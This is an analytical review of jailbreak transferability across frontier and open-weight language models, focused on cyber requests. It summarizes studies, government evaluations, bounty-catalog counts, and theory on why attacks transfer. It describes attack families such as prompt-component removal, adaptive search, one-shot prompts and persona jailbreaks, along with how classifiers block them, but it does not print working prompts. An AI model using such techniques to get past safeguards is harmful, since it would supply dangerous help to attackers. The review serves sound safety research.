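|---|---|---|---|
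| Muse Spark 1.1, reasoning high | 179 of 179 | none | An outside check |
| Muse Spark 1.1, reasoning off | 114 of 179 | none | An outside check for most requests, something else for the other 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | about half | none | Both an outside check and refusal training |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | none | Refusal training |
| Grok 4.5 | none | almost none | Refusal training |

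The Grok models' filters blocked 30% to 41% of the plain requests but none of the jailbroken ones. Grok 4.5 then declined nearly everything that got through. The jailbreak therefore transferred past the filter but failed against the model itself, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

On Muse Spark 1.1 with reasoning off, the jailbreak prompt lowered the share of blocked requests by 18 points, to 64%. With reasoning on, the system blocked every request, with or without the jailbreak. The researcher considers this fairly strong evidence that Meta monitors the model's reasoning, because the second condition added reasoning.

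These inferences are reasonable but unproven. A provider can respond to a blocked request with a short stock message, perhaps written by a small auxiliary model, that looks just like a refusal. Gemini 3.5 Flash may be an example. With reasoning on, it rarely returned an empty answer, but its median answer was only 33 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which could mean a monitor was cutting it off.

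An empty answer also doesn't show what the model itself would have done, as with Fable in FAR.AI's test. Requests that got empty answers are therefore missing data on whether models share weaknesses.

The researcher credits outside safeguards with much of the resistance to the prompt, noting that Llama 4 Maverick had none and failed completely, while Meta's later Muse Spark 1.1 held up. But the two models also differ in their training. Separating the effects would require testing Muse Spark with its classifiers off, which only Meta or a tester with special access could do.

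### Removing one part at a time

A smaller experiment was the most useful for explaining transfer. The prompt has six parts, all using techniques that others had already published. The researcher removed one part at a time, kept the rest as close to the original as possible, and measured how far the success rate fell. The experiment covered only some of the older models, with reasoning turned off.

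Removing the same part of the prompt affected models differently, which suggests that the prompt does not exploit a single flaw they all share. Removing one part cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 points, from 100% to about 2%, but cut it on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 49 points, to 47%. With 179 requests, sampling error on the 47% figure is about seven points either way, far too little to explain the difference.

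However, a simpler explanation must be ruled out. Both models may have the same flaw, with Gemini 2.5 Pro just being easier to jailbreak. If each part of the prompt adds some pressure, and a model complies once the total passes its threshold, then a model with a low threshold could still comply with many requests after a part is removed, while one with a high threshold would refuse them all. Compliance would then drop by different amounts even though the weakness was the same.

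The order of importance of the prompt's parts varied across models. The part that Claude 3.7 Sonnet depended on most was also vital for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, but three other parts were critical for Gemini 3 Flash, and a different one for Gemini 3 Pro. Differences in overall resistance can't produce this pattern by themselves, because they would leave the order the same on every model. The better explanation is that the prompt contains several ways to get past a model's safeguards, and that models differ in which of these work on them.

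A prompt can therefore work on two models for partly different reasons, as FAR.AI's combined attacks may have done on Grok and Gemini. So a developer that fixes the flaw another company found may not stop the prompt on its own model. A high transfer rate alone is also weak evidence that the models internally represent harmful requests in similar ways.

Models from the same developer don't necessarily share a weakness either. Removing the same part of the prompt left Gemini 2.5 Pro at 47% but almost completely disabled the prompt on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

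Removing one of the six parts made no difference on any model. That part may still matter, because another part could do the same job. In that case, removing either one alone would change nothing, but removing both might disable the prompt. Testing every combination of the six parts would require 2⁶ = 64 versions.

### How much weight the study can bear

One person designed the prompt, ran the test and interpreted the results. The researcher has not published the prompt, for good reason, so most outsiders can't repeat the work. The researcher has offered a private report to AI developers and government security institutes, which could check the work.

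The results come from a single run with one answer per request, but an attacker can keep asking. Take Kimi K3 with reasoning off, at a success rate of about 20%. If each request had an independent 20% chance on every attempt, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If the model instead always answers the same fifth of requests and refuses the rest, trying each request ten times gets no more answers than trying it once. These cases can't be distinguished from a single run.

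The study also used only one judge. The researcher had a coding agent confirm that each configuration with any successes included at least one clear and complete jailbreak. This makes it unlikely that the prompt only appeared to work across models, but it does not verify the percentages. Even substantial judging error would not erase the contrast between 100% and 0%, but it might erase the ten-point gap between cyber and other requests.

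Another jailbreaker independently developed a prompt that used similar techniques and worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researcher takes this as a sign of a natural weakness in current models. The evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't test transfer because the two prompts were different and worked on different models.

### MalwareBench and the effect of the judge

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is an older study that covered only malicious code and used several judges. It introduced MalwareBench, a set of 320 handwritten requests, paired each request with each of 11 published jailbreak methods, and sent the resulting 3,520 prompts to 29 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. All of these models are now old, and many were small coding models that were never at the frontier.

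Weak spots differed by model, as in the removal experiment. The method that worked best on Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly failed on Alibaba's Qwen-Coder-Turbo, which was more vulnerable to a different one. But the models helped with largely the same requests. The study scored responses from 0 (refusal) to 4 (complete, working malicious code). Requests for software that steals information averaged 1.82, while those for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, and for malware that downloads and spreads averaged 0.79.

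Together these findings suggest that researchers could overestimate transfer, because two models may seem vulnerable to the same jailbreak when both are just lenient toward certain kinds of request. Comparing methods within one kind of request would reduce this problem.

MalwareBench also shows how much the measured refusal rate depends on the judge. Li and colleagues had three models score the same answers. The average refusal rate under jailbreak was 45% with GPT-4o as judge, 63% with GPT-4o-mini and 41% with Llama 3.3. For DeepSeek-R1, the estimate doubled from 25% with GPT-4o to 50% with GPT-4o-mini. Three experts also labeled 300 of the answers. GPT-4o agreed with them on whether a model had refused 90% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini agreed 74% of the time.

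The study's abstract gives an average refusal rate of 39.92% under jailbreak, but the detailed results, averaged over the three judges, give 49.65%. Since the models refused 60.93% of the requests when asked plainly, the jailbreaks lowered refusals by either 21 or 11 percentage points. The ranking of models is more useful than either figure. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest refusal rate under two of the three judges, while the third, GPT-4o-mini, put a version of CodeLlama ahead of it.

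### Government tests of DeepSeek and its successors

The largest gap in a comparison of this kind comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US Department of Commerce, which evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. Under what CAISI called a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

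*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, a trade press article by Ticong (2025), gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The subjects included phishing and malware, but neither set of figures covers cyber alone.

The result is good evidence that a jailbreak can work almost every time on one company's models and rarely on another's, but the cause of the difference is less clear. Ticong writes that the evaluators ran all the models from local copies, but this cannot be right for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose parameters are not public. Part of the 86-point gap may come from safeguards around the hosted models, which a downloaded DeepSeek model lacks.

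CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek's newer flagship, V4 Pro, in April and reported on its capability and cost, but gave no jailbreak results. In other tests, the model's resistance depended heavily on the attack. The fixed prompt from the 23-model study worked on it nearly every time, but in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, it gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Across all the systems in that benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, though an average over many attacks can obscure one that works nearly every time.

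CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best source for a newer government test of cyber jailbreaks. It used 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. For each model, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one. This matches what a realistic attacker would do, but the jailbreak is not fixed, so two models' scores may come from different ones.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak against it tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI judged it potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models in its safeguard tests, which included DeepSeek V4. CAISI tested the American models with outside safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who had downloaded it would, so GLM-5.2's resistance came from its own training.

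CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks to develop working exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with no malicious purpose stated, and it never refused. Kimi K3, which had completely resisted the fixed prompt with reasoning on, behaved similarly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations, and that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

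An attacker may not need a jailbreak that transfers for this kind of dual-use work. Both models refused most or all requests with a stated criminal purpose, but helped with exploit development when requests omitted the purpose.

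## The same attacks on successive models from one developer

Developers replace their models every few months, and a jailbreak that works on one model may not work on the next. Claude Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak for cyber help than Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 showed no such improvement over Grok 4.3, although SpaceXAI had closed a gap in its biology safeguards.

### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's models with four families of automated attack. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, child safety and economic crime. The study ran all four families on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but only two on Fable 5.1, which followed in September 2026. Those two were an adaptive search and a one-shot attack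 that doesn't use the model's response. Each model received 15,652 attempts across these two attacks, one per request for each attack.

| Confirmed successes | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, all categories | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks, cyber only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

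Fable 5.1, the newest model, was the easiest to jailbreak overall, but it kept most of Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 on cyber requests. Out of about 1,450 cyber attempts on each model, 134 succeeded on Opus 4.8, 4 on Fable 5 and 17 on Fable 5.1. Attempts to get help with exploit development succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model.

Success rates in other categories changed in different directions between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The rate for child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5% under the adaptive search, while the rate for criminal and economic requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7% under the one-shot attack.

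Franco's study measures whether a method of attack keeps working from one model to the next. This is not quite transfer in the strict sense, because the adaptive search writes new prompts for each model.

A newer AI model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which further complicates the comparison. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both attacks, and should not have made child-safety requests harder to jailbreak. The first argument is weaker than it looks. A better writer should help the one-shot attack most, because that attack has no later prompts to make up for a poor first one, as a search does, and the one-shot success rate did rise most. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle whether the change of attacker explains the difference.

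### How strict judging changes the count

An attack counts as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rate the answer as harmful. Franco's June version, which covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, required two of three judges. One of those three confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it received, so in practice an answer needed only one vote from the other two. Under the new panel, total successes across all four attack families fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5.

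The new judging panel was stricter overall but slightly more lenient on cyber. Confirmed cyber successes against Opus 4.8 rose from 269 to 289, while child-safety successes under the adaptive search fell from 206 to 139. A single correction for lenient judging across all categories would therefore have been wrong for cyber.

The required number of votes also affects how the models rank when all categories are pooled:

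| Judges who must agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. Going from four votes to five cuts the rate by a factor of 4.2 for Opus 4.8 but only 2.0 for Fable 5.1, although Franco writes that the factor is similar for each model. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20% of the answers under review, while the other four confirmed 58% to 67%. The five-vote rate therefore mostly reflects which answers Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts.

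The panel saw only answers that an automated scorer had flagged during the attack, so it couldn't count any successes the scorer missed, which makes all these rates lower limits. Franco read a small random sample of the Fable 5.1 answers that all five judges had confirmed. Roughly a fifth opened like a refusal and then supplied what the attacker wanted, so a judge who read only the opening would have missed them. No one has checked the verdicts by hand on a larger scale.

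### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

FAR.AI's data allow a cleaner comparison because its fixed test used the same attacks on two successive Grok models. Under expert composition, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, including cyber, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

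Whatever SpaceXAI changed seems to have reduced the attacks' success only in biology. A filter may explain this, since Grok 4.5's system blocks most plain biology requests but no plain cyber requests. If the company added or tightened the biology filter between the two releases, attacks would have stopped working in biology and kept working elsewhere. Without the filter, the model itself might comply as often as before.

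The drop from ten to zero may exaggerate the improvement because FAR.AI used a threshold of 54 successes in 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on 56 biology requests with Grok 4.3 and 52 with Grok 4.5 would count only for Grok 4.3, even though little had changed. FAR.AI also tested the models two weeks apart and allowed Grok 4.5 longer answers, but the shorter limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers, so it can't explain much of the drop.

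The same test can't show whether Claude improved, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. However, Franco's attacks drew harmful cyber answers from Opus 4.8 in 9% of attempts. The results are compatible because Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for every request, while FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks.

### Counts from a bounty company

0DIN, a company that pays researchers to report jailbreaks, runs its catalog of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These are the company's own figures, and it sells a security scanner. Hall doesn't say how large the catalog was each time, what counted as working, or how many of the jailbreaks concerned cyber.

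If 0DIN retried all 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8, at least 80 of them failed on Fable 5. But its test ended early because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after release, so Hall calls 11 a minimum. It is unclear how much of the catalog 0DIN had left to try. Hall also writes that 0DIN did its run before the suspension, and expects the number to rise once researchers try their own techniques. Those successes would come from new attacks, so adding them to the 11 would not make it more comparable with the 91.

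0DIN's *claude-fable-5*, a results page for the scanner, lists 33 successes in 5,049 probes (0.65%) over three scans. The average of 11 per scan happens to match Hall's count.

A catalog of this kind also makes new models look more secure than they are. Researchers can submit jailbreaks only for models that already exist, so they had adjusted the attacks in the catalog to Opus 4.7 or its contemporaries, and nobody had had time to adjust one to Fable 5. Some of the fall from 91 to 11 would probably have occurred even if Fable 5 were no more secure than Opus 4.8.

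### Patched attacks

Developers patch attacks they know about, so repeating an old attack can make a specific patch look like a general improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier against one reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anyone who repeated the attack in July would have seen it almost always fail, but would have learned little about attacks that work differently. Anthropic also invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, so it should keep receiving new attacks to patch.

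Catalogs of reported jailbreaks are especially prone to this problem. If 0DIN's reports reach Anthropic, the company can train its next model or classifier on the same attacks that 0DIN will use to test it. The count of successful attacks would then fall even if an attacker with a new idea were as likely to succeed as before.

Franco's results with one family of ready-made templates are consistent with patching. The templates succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5. With six attempts per request, they worked on at most 1.0% of the requests to Opus 4.8. The one-shot attack, which used newly written prompts and one attempt per request, worked on 3.0%. The templates may just be weaker attacks, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic patched them.

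Comparing original prompts with rewritten ones, which FAR.AI's test did not do, would help here too. If only the original fails on the new model, the developer has probably patched the model against that specific wording. If both fail, the improvement is broader, though it may still be limited to the one idea behind that attack.

### Weaknesses behind a classifier

A classifier can stop an attack without changing how the model behind it would have responded. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 therefore means comparing their classifiers as well as the models themselves.

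In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 returned a non-empty answer in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 in 56.1% and Fable 5.1 in 76.4%. Empty answers cannot count as harmful. When Franco excluded them, the adaptive search succeeded at similar rates on all three models, with 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 therefore resisted that attack better than Opus 4.8 almost entirely because it returned fewer answers. The one-shot attack's success rates still differed between models after the exclusion, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

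Even these adjusted rates don't show what would happen without classifiers. A classifier is supposed to stop the most dangerous requests, so the unanswered ones are not a random sample. Franco does not report answer rates for cyber requests alone, so the near-zero cyber rates on the Fable models could be mostly due to classifiers.

There is good evidence that Fable 5.1's refusal training is not what prevents exploit development. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same parameters but looser safeguards. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known Firefox flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. These were capability tests, not jailbreaks, and the model may well refuse an openly criminal request. But if the model will build exploits when its developer removes the safeguards, those safeguards are probably a large part of why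 Franco's exploit-development category had no successes.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that classifiers can hide a decline from one model to the next. With safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker on cyber tasks about as well as Fable 5. Without the production classifiers or a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more open to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. The last two results cover 16 policy areas rather than cyber specifically, but they agree with Franco's finding that Fable 5.1 is weaker against the one-shot attack, and they make it less likely that the change of attacker explains the whole difference.

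The classifiers also changed between the two releases. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now ask the model to find software flaws, though not to develop exploits for them. Some of the increase from 4 to 17 cyber successes in Franco's data could therefore be help that Anthropic had decided to allow.

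The cleanest test would be to run the same cyber jailbreaks on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 with the classifiers off. If the same prompts worked on both, the newer model itself would still have the weakness, regardless of the results for Fable.

Requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag usually go to Opus 4.8, as they do with Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was the easiest of Franco's three models to jailbreak on cyber, so it may matter more to an attacker than the newer model does. Where this fallback is active, a jailbreak that fails on Fable 5.1 could still get its answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes from the fallback that Fable 5.1 gives no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 does. Franco's tests probably did not trigger the fallback often, since the Fable models' cyber rates would otherwise have been closer to 9%.

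## Why some models fall to the same jailbreaks

Classifiers make it hard to tell whether two hosted models share a weakness, so researchers who want to explain transfer mostly study open-weight models, whose only safeguard is refusal training. Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer from one such model to another if it works strongly on the first and the two models represent harmless text in similar ways.

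### Conflicting results from 2023 to 2025

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automatically generated jailbreaks on small open-weight models and tried them on commercial ones. The jailbreaks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. The researchers suspected that the jailbreaks worked better on the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models, had been trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs.

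The 2.1% rate does not hold for every Claude model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* quotes a rate from the same research of over 45% for Claude 1, so the 2.1% is presumably for Claude 2.

Meade, Patel and Reddy later found inconsistent transfer when they tried automatically generated jailbreaks on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). The final version of the paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), describes transfer as "poor and inconsistent" and links a model's resistance to how it learned to refuse. Models trained on example answers refused many plain requests but were highly vulnerable to the jailbreaks. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with attacks developed directly against them. Some failures to transfer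 may therefore be weak evidence that two models differ, because a target that resists nearly all jailbreaks will also resist those developed on a closely related model.

Image jailbreaks transferred even less well than text ones. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model but hardly ever another, and optimizing it against eight models at once did not help. Images transferred partially only between near-copies. On three models that were identical to the attacked one except for some extra training data, the image raised the score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that transfer required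 "highly similar" models, but acknowledged that they could not define the term mathematically.

### Measuring strength, similarity and transfer

Angell and colleagues supplied a definition and tested it on text. They used 20 models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 published jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and ran each prompt ten times on every model. An automated judge scored the resulting answers, about two million in total, from 0 to 1.

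As before, a prompt's strength on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest score. Collecting ten answers was useful because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1. With only one answer to such a prompt, a tester could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success.

Comparing how two models represent text takes more work. Each model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Two models' lists may differ in length, and numbers in the same position may be unrelated. The researchers therefore compared which prompts each model places close together. Suppose one model's three nearest neighbors for a prompt are {a, b, c} and another model's are {b, c, d}. The models share two of the four neighbors that appear in either set, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

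The study used 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbors of each, and pooled the overlaps into one score per pair of models. If two models share *m* of the 100 neighbors on average, then

similarity = *m* / (200 − *m*).

A score of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 of their 100 neighbors. Two models with unrelated representations would share about one neighbor by chance and score 0.005. Scores above 0.5 were rare.

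Using harmless prompts keeps the comparison fair. With harmful prompts, two models might look similar just because both had learned to refuse the same things, so the similarity score would partly measure the transfer it was supposed to predict. A smaller problem is that the researchers read the representations four-fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best. This choice probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

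They measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target model, counting a best score of at least 0.5 as a success. Their statistic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the target.

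For example, suppose two prompts that work on the target have source strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, and two that fail have strengths of 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a working prompt with a failing one, and the working prompt is stronger in three of them (0.8 exceeds both 0.5 and 0.1, while 0.3 exceeds only 0.1), so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that strength on the source doesn't help predict which prompts work on the target, and 1 would mean that every working prompt is stronger than every failing one.

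The AUROC is not a transfer rate, and it can be high even when most prompts that work on the source fail on the target. For example, if only 50 of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, the AUROC could still be close to 1, provided those 50 were the strongest on the source.

### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

Twenty models make 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. The similarity score is the same in both directions, and the researchers averaged the AUROC over the two directions, so the study has 190 distinct results.

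Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but between dissimilar ones it was sometimes weak and sometimes strong. Similarity thus seems to make transfer likely without being necessary for it. The removal experiment on the fixed prompt suggests that dissimilar models may sometimes share a jailbreak because different parts of the prompt are effective on each. Requests that are easy to jailbreak on every model would also raise the AUROC between models with little else in common.

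The relationship was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues infer that it strengthens as models get larger. They may be right, but they have little data to support this. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

A more serious complication is that in 57 of the 190 pairs, both models come from the same family. Such models are likely to share training data and safety training methods as well as representations, and any of these could make them fall to the same prompts. When the researchers experimentally raised the similarity of three pairs from different families, jailbreaks transferred better between them. This supports the view that similarity causes transfer, because each pair's family history was the same before and after the change. But the experiment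 is small and may have altered more than similarity. Transfer also did not rise in step with the similarity score, perhaps because the score reflects only one depth in each model.

Jailbreaks can also transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other, a difference that matters to an attacker but is hidden by averaging the two directions. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3.2 model with a Qwen 2.5 model that was easier to jailbreak. Jailbreaks built on the Llama model worked better on the Qwen model than those built on the Qwen model worked on the Llama model. A symmetric similarity score can't explain this difference, so any explanation must include the target's own resistance. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, but it fits the finding by Meade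 and colleagues that the type of safety training matters a great deal.

### Gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an older explanation for shared jailbreaks, called mismatched generalization, that does not mention similarity. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model picks up abilities for which it never learned when to refuse. It may then answer requests that draw on those abilities as if it had never had safety training. If this is the main cause, two models fall to the same jailbreak because both developers left the same kind of input out of safety training.

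Wei and colleagues also describe a conflict between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of their test requests against leading models of the time, including GPT-4. This is good evidence that such weaknesses exist, but it doesn't establish why only some pairs of models would share them.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about the evidence:

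| Observation | If shared representations cause transfer | If gaps in safety training cause transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar pairs never showed weak transfer | Expected | Also expected, if similar models usually had similar safety training |
| Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer | Needs another cause | Expected where both developers left the same gap |
| Raising similarity raised transfer | Expected | Not expected, unless the change also reproduced the gaps |
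| Separate training runs on the same data broke on partly different prompts | Expected if the runs led to different representations | Hard to explain |

In Chang and colleagues' set of 150 small models, the prompts that broke copies from one pretraining run overlapped more than the prompts that broke models from separate runs on the same data. All the models had the same safety training, so if gaps in the training material were the whole cause, the overlap should have been almost as high between separate runs. Something that varies between runs must also matter, and an obvious candidate is how each model learns to represent text.

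*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the 20-model study, reports that jailbreaks in which a model is asked to adopt a persona transfer far more often than jailbreaks written in a cipher. It concludes that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. But some of the 20 models are tiny, and a model that can't read a cipher can't answer a request written in it. Mismatched generalization would also predict this failure, because it requires the model to have the relevant ability. A fairer test would include only models shown to be able to read the cipher. If ciphers still transferred poorly among those models, that would support the shared-representations explanation.

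The explanations are also partly compatible. Safety training uses limited examples, and a model presumably extends what it learns from them to inputs it represents similarly. Two models with similar representations and similar training examples would then have similar gaps. Angell and colleagues claim only that failed generalization is not the full explanation.

The practical disagreement is about how much developers can achieve by improving safety training. If gaps in that training are the main problem, a developer can close many of them by training on a wider range of inputs. If the problem lies in how models represent text, wider training will do less, so Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers outside the model, which a developer can inspect and replace separately. Wei and colleagues also doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, and argue that safety mechanisms need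 to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Text, images and two meanings of "similar"

Image jailbreaks failed to transfer between the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, even though many of those models shared components. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that this is because transfer depends on where an attack enters the model. Models trained on similar data respond to text in similar ways, even if they represent it differently internally. A change to the text can therefore affect two models alike, but a change made directly to one model's internal representations usually won't work on the other.

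A simplified case makes the point exactly. Let a network compute

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*),

where *φ* turns the input *x* into a list of *H* numbers and *w* combines them into an output. A second network stores the same information in rotated form, as *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*), and uses the weights *Q*ᵀ*w* to compensate for the rotation *Q*. Its output is

(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*)) = *w* · *φ*(*x*),

the same as the first network's for every input. Any change to the input therefore transfers perfectly.

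Adding a change *d* directly to the internal list moves the first network's output by *w* · *d* and the second's by *w* · (*Qd*). If *Q* is a random rotation and *d* is the most damaging change of its size for the first network, the second network's output is equally likely to move in the same direction as the first's or the opposite one. The average size of the second network's movement is about √(2/(π*H*)) of the first's. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, where *H* = 4,096, this is about 1.2%.

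On this account, an image behaves more like an internal change than like text, because it reaches the language model through a connecting component that differs between models. To test this, Gupta and colleagues built text jailbreaks on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others from the same collection. Success rates on the other models ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that they were higher when the underlying language model was the same. Text jailbreaks could therefore transfer between vision-language models, where image jailbreaks had failed. Internal changes mostly failed to transfer between independently developed language models, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of a single Llama model.

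Text attacks transfer between the rotated networks however different their internal numbers are. This need not contradict Angell and colleagues, because the two studies define similarity differently. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so each prompt keeps the same nearest neighbors, and the rotated networks would get a perfect score on neighbor overlap. Gupta and colleagues' main measure compares the internal numbers directly. It was below 0.05 for independently developed models and above 0.9 for versions of the same model. On a second measure, which rotation doesn't affect, some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99.

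The two studies are therefore compatible. Text jailbreaks may transfer between models that only arrange prompts in roughly the same way, whereas image jailbreaks also need the models' internal numbers to match. The mathematics illustrates this distinction but can't predict how often a particular jailbreak will transfer, because real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

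### Frontier models and cyber requests

This evidence does not yet show whether two current frontier models share a weakness. All 20 models in the study by Angell and colleagues date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers ran them without outside classifiers. With classifiers on, a jailbreak might not transfer even between two nearly identical models.

The similarity score also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders don't have for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Two developers could run the same 10,000 harmless prompts through their own models and exchange only the lists of neighbors, which would reveal far less than sharing the parameters. An institute with access to both models could then test the predicted transfer by sending each the same jailbreaks with the classifiers off.

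It is unclear whether frontier models are becoming more alike in ways that affect jailbreak transfer. Angell and colleagues favor the hypothesis that models converge on shared representations despite differences in design and training, which would make transfer more common. Gleave's impression is that training methods have diverged, which would make it less common. Both could be right if representations are converging while safety training and classifiers improve faster at some companies than at others.

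The evidence is even more limited for cyber requests. Angell and colleagues pool the 313 harmful requests across many subjects, so the results could differ for exploit development alone. Both models may also answer some dual-use requests without a jailbreak, and these requests could raise the AUROC even if the jailbreak had no effect.

### Using small models to catch jailbreaks

Defenders can use transfer as well. A guard that reads only the incoming prompt misses many jailbreaks, because the wording may look harmless. A guard that also reads the model's answer has more evidence, but generating that answer first takes compute. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* tests a design that doesn't need the large model's answer. A very small model quickly drafts several answers, and an existing guard reads them together with the prompt. If the jailbreak also works on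 the small model, the guard can detect it from the harmful drafts before the large model starts.

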